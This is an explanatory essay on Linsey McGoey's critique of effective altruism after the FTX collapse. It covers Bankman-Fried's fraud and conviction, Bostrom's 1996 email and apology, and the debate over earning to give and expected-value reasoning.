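# Linsey McGoey's critique of effective altruism after the FTX collapse

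## Effective altruism, FTX and McGoey's earlier work on philanthropy

Linsey McGoey is a Canadian sociologist at the University of Essex in England, where she is a professor studying philanthropy and the social uses of ignorance. Her 2015 book on the Gates Foundation made her one of the better-known academic critics of billionaire giving. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, she turned to effective altruism, the charitable movement that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly championed and funded. She criticized the movement in a January 2023 article for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* and on the podcast *Citations Needed* a year later. She had developed much of her argument before the collapse, in her work on other rich donors.

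### Effective altruism and its vocabulary

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its intellectual starting point is a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything comparably important should do so, whether the victim is a child drowning in a nearby pond or a stranger on another continent. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, in 2011, and the people around the two groups settled on the name "effective altruism" late that year.

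80,000 Hours became known early on for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that a banker who gives away half of a large salary might pay for several aid workers, and so do more good than by becoming one.

Critics often trace this way of thinking to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Effective altruists don't have to be utilitarians, as MacAskill has said, but many are, and both groups tend to compare totals. When outcomes are uncertain, the comparison is usually based on expected value, which is the average of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. Someone who cares only about expected value will prefer it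 to a project that is certain to save 90, even though it has a nine in ten chance of failing.

The same arithmetic leads some effective altruists to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a million years, people not yet born will vastly outnumber those alive now, and a very small reduction in the risk of extinction can have a higher expected value than a large gift to poor people today. By 2022, longtermism was the part of the movement that Bankman-Fried most visibly funded.

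### The rise and collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried came across effective altruism as a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill met him in 2012 and made the case to him for earning to give. Bankman-Fried took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and donated about half his pay. In 2017 he started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he launched FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell digital currencies.

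Owning both FTX and Alameda enabled Bankman-Fried to commit the fraud. He falsely told customers that FTX kept their deposits separate from its own assets and gave Alameda no special treatment. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), he had colleagues alter FTX's computer code so that Alameda could withdraw effectively unlimited amounts, and he moved billions of dollars of deposits to it. He spent the money on investments, real estate and political contributions to candidates of both parties, and used it to repay billions that Alameda owed to lenders, whom he had misled with false financial statements.

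The scheme collapsed in 2022. Rising interest rates helped to bring down cryptocurrency prices, and Alameda's net asset value fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX turned out to be about $8 billion short, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

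The most direct loss for effective altruists was the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker that opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It had committed about $160 million by September. Its whole team and MacAskill, an unpaid adviser, resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said in a public statement that they could no longer process grants, would probably be unable to honour many of those already promised, and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business behind the fund.

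Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022. A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis A. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Associated Press). Molly White, who writes a cryptocurrency newsletter, notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic gained so much value after the collapse that it paid for a substantial part of the restitution. Kaplan had already refused to give Bankman-Fried any credit for money recovered for victims.

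Bankman-Fried's appeal centred on the claim that the judge should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The federal appeals court in Manhattan rejected this on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the judges held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". On that reasoning, the fraud did not depend on whether his investments paid off.

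Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. His petition again raises the question of victims' losses and challenges the forfeiture as an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The petition appears to be the latest step in the case as of early December 2026.

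### McGoey's books and the idea of strategic ignorance

McGoey had studied ignorance for some fifteen years before FTX collapsed. Her doctoral thesis, *The Value of Ignorance*, which she finished at the London School of Economics in 2007, was about antidepressant drugs. From this work she developed the concept of strategic ignorance, her term for not knowing, or not asking, in ways that serve the interests of the powerful. It differs from lying because a liar knows the truth. An executive who takes care never to see an awkward report can later sincerely deny having known about it. McGoey discusses the concept at book length in *The Unknowers: How Strategic Ignorance Rules the World* (2019).

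McGoey's *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015) criticises philanthrocapitalism, or large-scale giving run on business methods, with a focus on the Gates Foundation. The journalist Matthew Bishop popularised the word in the 2000s as a term of praise, and his 2008 book on the subject, written with Michael Green, was subtitled *How the Rich Can Save the World*. McGoey uses the same word but rejects the claim behind it that private gain and public benefit go together.

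### The argument before the collapse

McGoey and Gordon-Farleigh's *Linsey McGoey* (2022), an interview in the autumn issue of the British magazine *STIR*, is the clearest statement of her position just before FTX fell. It mentions neither Bankman-Fried nor effective altruism, so it shows which parts of her later criticism predate the scandal.

McGoey first argued that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gave a century ago in much the same hands-on, results-minded way that the Gates Foundation presents as new. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who tried to make factory work efficient, influenced the experts who advised them. Rockefeller and Carnegie were both religious, and both partly accepted the churches' teaching that giving is good for the giver whatever it does for the recipient. But they also insisted that donors should measure results, which they saw as the modern alternative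 to church charity. McGoey traced this idea to a "utilitarian turn" in the nineteenth century.

The historical record supports her on this. The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission, which began work in 1909, surveyed hookworm infection county by county across the American South while treating people for it, and few foundations today would find this approach unusual.

McGoey blamed management scholars for the widespread belief that effective giving is recent. She blamed above all Michael Porter and Mark Kramer, whom she placed at Harvard and who, in her account, claimed in a series of articles that earlier foundations had paid no attention to effectiveness or impact. She thought the claim was wrong and the evidence for it cherry-picked, but she was more interested in how it helped donors. If the old foundations failed because their giving was unscientific, a donor with better methods can expect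 to succeed, and nobody has to ask how the donor got rich. She called the error "historical amnesia or deliberate forgetting". It is also a fair example of strategic ignorance, her own term, though she didn't use it at that point.

McGoey told Gordon-Farleigh that "the real reason philanthropy is not effective" is that rich donors' business practices feed the problems, such as hunger and wage theft, that their gifts are supposed to correct. On this view, Rockefeller and Carnegie were efficient enough, but they were giving back only a little of what an industrial system had taken from its workers, while the system continued to take more. She also objected that any gift is voluntary and piecemeal, with no guarantee of another.

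The complaint about business practices has little force against a donor who made a fortune harmlessly. The complaint about voluntary giving applies to every donor, but it is less damaging, because a defender of philanthropy can agree that gifts are no substitute for public services and still want those gifts to be as useful as possible.

McGoey's historical argument also has a gap. She showed that the ambition to give efficiently is old, but the methods may still have improved. A modern foundation can draw on randomised trials, which Carnegie didn't have. These trials test a programme by choosing at random who receives it and comparing them with people who don't. If the methods have improved, poor methods may explain part of the old foundations' failure, alongside any harm done by their founders' factories.

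She supported the claim about business with the example of care homes. When hedge funds take them over, she said, more of the income goes to profits and dividends and less to staff and services, but people accept the result as efficient because the financial returns look good. She concluded that corporate gain comes at the community's expense, and called the philanthrocapitalists' belief in mutual benefit "a provably false claim". One industry is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The example does refute the view that profit always serves the public, but it doesn't show how often profit harms the public. Showing that a particular donor's profits did so would require evidence from that donor's own business.

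McGoey also denied that the new philanthropy had produced much more money. Gordon-Farleigh said to her that giving in the United States has stayed at around 2 per cent of national income for more than fifty years, despite philanthrocapitalists' claims about unleashing generosity. She agreed, but described the figure as foundation spending, which looks like a slip. Two per cent is the usual estimate for all American charitable giving, most of which comes from individuals. Foundations give well under half a per cent of national income, and their share of total giving has grown since the 1970s. Her point therefore holds for total giving but not for the large foundations she was talking about. She also said, correctly, that governments spend far more on aid and welfare than the Gates Foundation does.

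In McGoey's account, size also matters because a big funder influences everyone else. Small charities learn to resemble the organisations that get grants. They adopt the funder's priorities and spend money on reports to prove they have met them, until the people they were set up to help are almost the last to be considered. McGoey conceded that nobody forces charities to do this, but one that goes its own way may find no one to fund it. Her objections to measurement itself are part of the same argument.

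When Gordon-Farleigh asked about strategic ignorance, McGoey answered with a case from that September. Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, had transferred most of the shares in his $3 billion company to the Holdfast Collective, a type of non-profit that can spend on politics far more freely than an ordinary foundation. Newspapers praised the gesture as selfless. McGoey pointed to the tax advantages, which she put at about £700 million, and described philanthropy as "useful camouflage" for the accumulation of wealth. The tax saving supports her point less than it seems to, because the family would have owed the money if it had sold the shares or passed them on, and by giving them away it kept neither the shares nor the proceeds. Her case is stronger on the political power that comes with such a gift, since Chouinard's causes gained a very large and lasting source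 of money that no voter had any say in.

She was less sure that exposing such things does any good. She said critics should speak openly of "predatory philanthropists" but stop hoping for a public epiphany about what corporations do, because people already know that exploitation exists and want to hear what could replace it. This is in tension with her theory that power depends on things staying unknown. Perhaps the ignorance that matters to her is that of donors and their advisers, who have a reason not to look, while the public's problem is that it sees no alternative. The alternative she proposed was higher taxes on the rich and better public services, and she placed the solutions "outside the sphere of charity".

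## What McGoey argued after the collapse

McGoey's main text on effective altruism, *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*, appeared in Jacobin on 19 January 2023, ten weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The summary under the headline names Bankman-Fried among the movement's billionaire backers and calls the result "reactionary, often racist intellectual defenses of inequality". Magazine editors usually write headlines and summaries, so the wording of both may not be McGoey's. The article itself opens with an email from 1996 and mentions the FTX affair only once, while describing another man's career.

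### From Bostrom's email to the movement

The email's author was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival and humanity's long-term prospects. McGoey suggests that an institute with that name should at least hold cosmopolitan and egalitarian ideas. Yet Bostrom, its director, had once written that "blacks are more stupid than whites", and in her view he withdrew the language but not the claim in the apology he had just published.

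McGoey connects Bostrom to effective altruism through longtermism, which Bostrom defends and which MacAskill had made fashionable with his 2022 bestseller *What We Owe the Future*. She describes longtermism as essentially the idea that future people, however distant, have the same moral worth as people alive today. She says the idea looks harmless, but that reactionary conservatives and technology magnates have responded to it by giving both men large amounts of research money. Her definition leaves out the claim that critics usually dispute, which is that people alive today can reliably help future people. Someone can doubt this and still agree that future people matter equally.

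She then asks why billionaires find these ideas so attractive. Her central argument is that effective altruism is at heart a conservative movement, because it presents billionaires as the solution to global poverty when they are its cause. In her account, it gives the very rich a moral justification for their position, and its leaders get grants, book endorsements and invitations to Californian retreats. McGoey had made much the same argument about Rockefeller and Carnegie in 2022. She again asserts the link between wealth and poverty without examining how any of the movement's donors made their money. This omission is odd because prosecutors had charged one of them with fraud a month earlier.

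McGoey comes closest to showing that the ideas themselves favour the rich when she cites a sentence from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal. He later worked at Bostrom's institute and then ran the FTX Foundation until the collapse. McGoey grants that many effective altruists disagree with him. His career alone is weak evidence for her claim that the people with the most extreme pro-rich politics seem to get the best jobs.

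McGoey also leaves out Beckstead's reason. He argued that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them might do more for later generations. He wasn't claiming that their lives are worth more in themselves. Other things are also seldom equal, since it costs far less to save a life in a poor country. The sentence still helps her case, because giving so much weight to the far future led Beckstead from counting everyone equally to ranking the rich first.

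McGoey is kinder to the rank and file. Many people read MacAskill's earlier book *Doing Good Better*, sincerely wanted to help the poorest, and now feel cheated by a hierarchy of media-friendly men and the billionaires those men admire. She thinks these readers are right to feel cheated.

### Sweatshops, James Mill and Marx

McGoey met some of the movement's leaders in its early days, when she was a researcher at Oxford. She had been a journalist and activist, reporting on campaigns against trade rules that kept medicines and tax revenue from poor countries. At first she thought she and the effective altruists shared a cause. But she writes that many of those she met talked about ending global poverty without ever having heard of the World Trade Organization or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their ignorance seemed to embolden them. She names none of them, so the story is hard to check.

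The example McGoey documents is a chapter of *Doing Good Better* called "The Moral Case for Sweatshop Goods", in which MacAskill writes that economists on the left and right agree that sweatshops benefit people in poor countries. According to McGoey, he relies on the famous economists Paul Krugman and Jeffrey Sachs and on newspaper columns by Nicholas Kristof, and ignores a large body of research from the global South on lost tax revenue and on governments bullied into harsh IMF loans. She calls this strategic ignorance. She suggests that facing the opposing evidence might have forced MacAskill to rethink a philosophy that, in her account, urges the richest 1 per cent to prey on the poor as much as they can, provided they later give the money away.

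The research McGoey cites doesn't address MacAskill's argument that factory jobs, bad as they are, are better than the other work open to the same people, so a boycott would hurt them. That could be true even in a country that loses tax revenue and signs a ruinous loan. A randomised trial in Ethiopia provides better evidence against him. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon found that a factory job offer did little for applicants' incomes over the following year, and that factory work harmed their health. But they reported this in 2016, after MacAskill's book was published, so he can't have been avoiding it when he wrote the book.

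McGoey thinks the habit of strategic ignorance goes back to the beginnings of utilitarianism. James Mill, an ally of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the father of John Stuart Mill, published a three-volume history of India in 1817 and later had a senior career in the East India Company. He had chosen not to visit India, so that local norms wouldn't influence him. McGoey quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that Mill seemed to think this made the history more objective. Mill is a clearer example than MacAskill, because he is known to have stayed away from India deliberately, whereas McGoey has to guess at MacAskill's motive.

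McGoey says this wilful blindness enraged later opponents of utilitarianism such as Friedrich Nietzsche and Karl Marx. She quotes Marx's insults to Bentham from the first volume of *Capital* and summarizes his view as being that arrogance and ignorance, bred in elite institutions, caused the worst excesses of British moral philosophy. She adds that the same is true of effective altruism, and so uses Marx to connect her complaint about ignorance with her complaint about Oxford.

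Marx's text supports only part of that summary. In the passage, which the magazine *Fourth International* reprinted in 1941 as *Theory Among the Anglo-Saxons*, Marx does accuse Bentham of smugness and of reproducing without talent what French writers had already said with spirit. But he mainly objects to Bentham's method. Marx writes that to know what is useful for a dog, one must study the nature of dogs. He says Bentham never studied people in the same way and simply took the English shopkeeper as the normal human being. Marx doesn't blame universities for this. Bentham had studied at Oxford and despised it, and he inspired the founders of a rival university in London.

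Marx's actual complaint might have given McGoey a stronger argument. She says that Mill judged India from London and MacAskill judged factory work from an American newspaper, and that neither found out enough about the people concerned. MacAskill could reply that Kristof had at least asked someone, since one of Kristof's columns quotes a Cambodian woman who said she would love a factory job.

### Earning to give, donors and utilitarianism

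McGoey only alludes to "earning to give", in the remark about the 1 per cent preying on the poor, and never uses the phrase. The remark is a hostile description of the advice, and she neither sets out nor answers the reasoning behind it. She also doesn't mention that Bankman-Fried had followed the advice.

McGoey is much more direct about billionaires, but her point is moral and political: they pay for a movement that makes them look good. She gives no figures for any donor and doesn't raise the practical worry, common after FTX fell, that a movement with so few large funders can suddenly lose much of its income.

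McGoey places effective altruism in a utilitarian tradition running from Bentham to Singer. She says its supporters believe that measurable effects, counted in lives saved, are the only rational basis for charitable spending. "Only" is too strong, but the description broadly fits the movement's early work on global health. It doesn't fit the longtermism she attacks in the same article. Nobody can measure lives saved centuries from now, so longtermists use expected value instead, which McGoey doesn't discuss. She also doesn't claim that utilitarian reasoning led Bankman-Fried to steal.

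A year later, McGoey was the guest on an episode of *Citations Needed*, a media criticism podcast. In the episode description, the hosts call effective altruism "deeply reactionary" (Citations Needed, 2024). They say it treats the rich as uniquely qualified to decide about public welfare, often gives cover to eugenics and racism, and recycles a hundred-year-old ideology of benevolent control by the wealthy. Some of this closely resembles what McGoey had already published, particularly the complaint that the movement casts the wealthy as the solution to problems they cause. The hosts also quote a 2013 *Washington Post* headline about earning to give, "Join Wall Street. Save the world". But they wrote the description themselves and attribute none of these opinions to McGoey, so it can't be used to fill the gaps in her article.

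### Bostrom's email and apology

Bostrom wrote the email at 23, as a student in London, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. In a thread about offensive ways of communicating, he gave the sentence about black people as an example of the blunt style he enjoyed, and said he thought it was true. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, quotes him at length. Based on what he had read, he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ, but he said he might be wrong about the facts and denied disliking black people. He then used a racial slur to show how most listeners would take the sentence.

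In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archive, and he published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it "disgusting" and said it did "not accurately represent my views, then or now". He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups.

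McGoey objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur but did little to challenge the claim about IQ. She is right that he never plainly said it was false, and The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* had also noted that he didn't explicitly apologise for the substance of what he said about IQ. But she also says that he appears to stand by the claim and that he insists the science of IQ is robust enough to support it. Nothing in the apology supports that, and the only causes of unequal abilities he endorses are social ones. Leaving the genetic question open was a poor answer from someone who had once written so crudely about race, but he didn't repeat what he had written.

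McGoey also criticises Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague, who tweeted on 11 January that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". She replies that racial slurs were offensive in 1996 too, and that the main problem was the worldview behind the email.

She spends roughly the second half of the article on the science. She notes that people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA and that there is more genetic variation within supposed races than between them. She also cites experiments in which black students did worse on a test when researchers described it as a measure of ability, though later and larger studies have often failed to reproduce this effect. Her best evidence is that black Americans in 1978 scored about as well on one standard test as white Americans had in 1932. Genes can't have changed much in 46 years, so a gap of that size can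 arise from living conditions alone. This is a good answer to the email, but it doesn't address whether effective altruism serves the rich.

Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that Bostrom had also listed "dysgenic pressures" among threats to humanity, meaning the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children and gradually make the species less intelligent. He raised this in a 2002 paper, where he added that IQ scores had in fact been rising. The paper makes it harder to dismiss the email as a young man's provocation, but it is evidence only about Bostrom.

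### The reaction among effective altruists

The email is fifteen years older than the name "effective altruism", but Bostrom's institute later became close to the movement. Toby Ord worked there, and in its last years it shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Effective altruists' reaction in 2023 is therefore better evidence about them than the email is.

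The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and declared that "all people count equally". Hashim (2023) posted the statement, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, on the movement's online forum on 12 January, the day after Sandberg's tweet and a week before McGoey's article. McGoey quotes the tweet but doesn't mention the statement.

Many members disliked it. The top-voted reply, with 177 points in one copy of the thread, came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He denied that equality was a core belief of the movement. He argued that effective altruists weigh people about equally because human minds differ so little, and he doubted that any differences would match old racist ideas. But if populations turned out to differ greatly in the relevant ways, he saw no deep principle that would protect the movement from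 uncomfortable conclusions. Other members answered that equal concern for everyone's well-being, whatever their abilities, is such a principle. The Centre replied that it had meant this, and edited its introductory essay to make that clearer.

Habryka's comment supports McGoey's case better than anything Bostrom wrote in 1996, because a well-known effective altruist was treating human equality as a finding that evidence could overturn, and many readers approved. They may have been voting for other parts of his comment, such as his complaint that the statement was empty public relations. Forum readers also supported people on McGoey's side. Habiba Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023), which has 231 points on the forum's *Bostrom apology* page, called the apology defensive and said that the email "would have been offensive in the 90s and it is offensive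 now". McGoey made the same point in her reply to Sandberg. The summary's phrase "often racist" doesn't fit a movement that argued about the email openly and whose central organisation condemned it within days.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford condemned the email, suspended Bostrom and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. These findings don't settle McGoey's objection, which was to his claim about intelligence. She had already acknowledged that he seemed to believe sincerely that he wasn't a racist.

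The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after a dispute that began before the controversy over the email. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) reports that Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The institute's final report, quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, admitted that "we did not invest enough in university politics".

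This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that elite universities produced effective altruism. Oxford housed the institute for 19 years, but Ough found little sign that the university's philosophers valued the work, and outside donors paid for the institute's growth. When relations worsened, the institute asked its biggest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. The request was poorly received, but it shows researchers seeking a rich funder's help against the institution that employed them. It illustrates the influence McGoey attributes to wealthy donors better than any example in her article.

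## Earning to give and utilitarian reasoning

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill recalls meeting Bankman-Fried for lunch in 2012, just before giving a careers talk in Boston. By his account, Bankman-Fried was a student of about 20 who had been active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics and was choosing between earning to give, politics and journalism. Six months later, at a vegan conference, Bankman-Fried told him that he had got an internship at Jane Street. According to a 2022 profile published by Sequoia Capital, an FTX investor, MacAskill had suggested the internship himself.

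On either account, MacAskill influenced Bankman-Fried's choice of career more than his moral outlook. Bankman-Fried, whose parents taught law at Stanford, told MacAskill that he had grown up in a consequentialist household, one that judged actions by their results alone. Around that time he was also defending strict utilitarianism on a blog. Effective altruists gave him a plan for acting on these beliefs, and later much of what he needed to start a business. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said that all of Alameda's first employees and funding came from the movement.

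### The argument and its dangers

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* explains the reasoning through Jeff Kaufman, a former Google software engineer. In its example, an engineer earning $250,000 gives away half, enough to pay nearly two charity directors $65,000 each. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, that half saved about 200 people.

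The illustration counts the engineer's own work as neutral. Plenty of well-paid work is harmful, and MacAskill addressed this in his early academic writing on careers. He argued that if a graduate turns down a job at a bank, someone else will take it and probably give away much less. The bank does about the same harm either way, so the graduate mainly changes how much money goes to charity.

This kind of advice drew criticism long before FTX. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 essay for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan recalled that 80,000 Hours had "raised eyebrows" by steering graduates towards banking rather than aid work. The deeper worry is that if the right act is whichever does the most good, no kind of work is off limits in principle. On this reasoning, a big enough donation can outweigh the harm a job does, and a risk is worth taking whenever the possible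 gain is large enough.

The argument about the bank can't excuse FTX, because nobody was waiting to commit the same fraud in Bankman-Fried's place. The argument about risk fits his conduct better, and he made it in public. Most people are right to avoid huge gambles with their own money, since a second million dollars improves their lives less than the first. But Bankman-Fried thought that the world's problems could absorb many billions before an extra dollar did noticeably less good, and that a donor should therefore maximise the expected amount.

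He said this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2022. According to the episode summary, listeners should prefer a 10 per cent chance of donating $15 billion to the certainty of donating $1 billion, because the gamble has an expected value of $1.5 billion. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried went further in a talk to effective altruists at Stanford, saying that people who were more than 30 per cent sure of reaching their target were almost certainly not ambitious enough, and that a good plan would often have a median donation of about zero.

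In all these examples, the donor at worst has nothing left to give. At FTX, customers could also lose their savings, and many did. Anyone who leaves their losses out of the calculation will overrate reckless plans.

### The double-or-nothing bet

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded ten months before FTX failed, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about its expected value. Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that the answer was yes.

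Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance that anything survives falls by almost half.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths left after winning every round | Expected number of Earths |
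|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22 per cent higher than at the start, but all of it comes from a roughly one in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths. Each further round raises the expected value by another 2 per cent, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, even though a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

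Bankman-Fried accepted the game as a pure hypothetical, though he wanted to assume that the two Earths wouldn't affect each other and wondered how anyone could know the odds. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox is an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game that has an infinite expected payout but that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". He later admitted that expected-value reasoning runs into trouble with infinite quantities, but he didn't apply that to Cowen's game.

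One well-known way to avoid the trap is the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much gamblers should stake if they want their money to grow steadily. At these odds, the stake is 2 per cent of what they have, and it is never everything. Bankman-Fried knew the formula and publicly argued for taking more risk than it allows. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, endorsed "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage" on a blog.

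At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Kaplan called Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, presented the remark alongside the exchange from his interview with Bankman-Fried. An answer to a thought experiment is still weak evidence about a fraud, because the player in Cowen's game knows the odds and that they are favourable, while nobody at FTX could have known the odds of replacing billions of dollars before customers asked for them. The interview does show that Bankman-Fried was unusually willing to accept alarming conclusions from expected-value calculations.

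### MacAskill's explanation of the fraud

No defender of effective altruism appears to have answered McGoey by name. MacAskill's statements were about FTX, and the philosophers and forum writers who defended the movement answered other critics who had made similar complaints.

MacAskill wrote in November 2022, as FTX was collapsing, that effective altruists had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years. If Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he added, "he must have thought he was above such considerations". His claim about effective altruists had some basis, since he had warned in *What We Owe the Future*, published three months earlier, that calculations in favour of doing harm for a good cause are almost never correct in practice.

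In 2024 he gave a fuller account to Clearer Thinking. He had at first feared that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet headed "cost-benefit analysis of fraud", but it didn't, and he now doubts that there was a careful calculation. He points out that the fraud had terrible expected value from any point of view, including a utilitarian one. That would explain why a competent utilitarian wouldn't have committed it, but an overconfident one could have miscalculated.

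MacAskill's better evidence comes from *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by the Harvard business professor Eugene Soltes. Soltes found that these criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits. They often act almost without thinking, with nobody to correct them, and their victims are distant enough to seem like numbers on a screen. MacAskill also found an old Facebook comment in which Bankman-Fried said that the point of an essay against "the ends justify the means" was obvious.

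Ellison's testimony at the trial is harder for him to explain. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility, and that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that framework. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. But the prosecutors didn't need a philosophical motive to prove fraud, and it is an odd thing to invent. Just after the collapse, Bankman-Fried himself told the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, which could mean that he had never cared about doing good or only that he had never believed in the conventional rules.

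Ellison's evidence makes it likely that Bankman-Fried's philosophy weakened an inhibition that most executives have, though it doesn't prove that he did a utilitarian calculation before taking the deposits. MacAskill allows for something similar. He worries about moral licensing, in which people who see themselves as good give themselves permission to behave badly, and about an attitude to risk that gave too little attention to what could go wrong. This is nearly enough for critics to argue that the ideas played a part, which is a much weaker charge than saying effective altruism told Bankman-Fried to steal.

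The movement's record on risk is mixed. A group of early Alameda employees, many of them effective altruists, left in April 2018, partly over risk management and business ethics. But an 80,000 Hours article urging readers to be more ambitious used Bankman-Fried as a case study. It also advised them to limit the downsides, but its advice on backup plans covered their own savings, health and careers and did not discuss how a failed venture might affect its customers.

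### Earning to give after FTX

Defenders often say that critics of earning to give are attacking old advice. According to the entry *80,000 Hours* on the effective altruism forum's wiki, the organisation has favoured direct work, such as research and policy, since around 2015. This is a fair answer to critics who say the movement today steers people into banking, but it doesn't apply to Bankman-Fried, who took the advice in 2012 or 2013, when 80,000 Hours was still promoting it heavily. His success also drew new attention to earning to give. MacAskill cited him on podcasts as an example of it, and 80,000 Hours featured him on its page about it. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a notice to his podcast episode withdrawing its endorsement.

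80,000 Hours now says that earning to give isn't typically the best way to have an impact but belongs on some readers' shortlists. It recommends only jobs that are morally neutral or positive, and typically donating 20 to 50 per cent of salary. It says readers shouldn't take a harmful job even if they think their donations would outweigh the harm, and that those who believe they are the exception are "almost certainly not". 80,000 Hours held this position before the FTX scandal, and published a long article against harmful careers in 2017.

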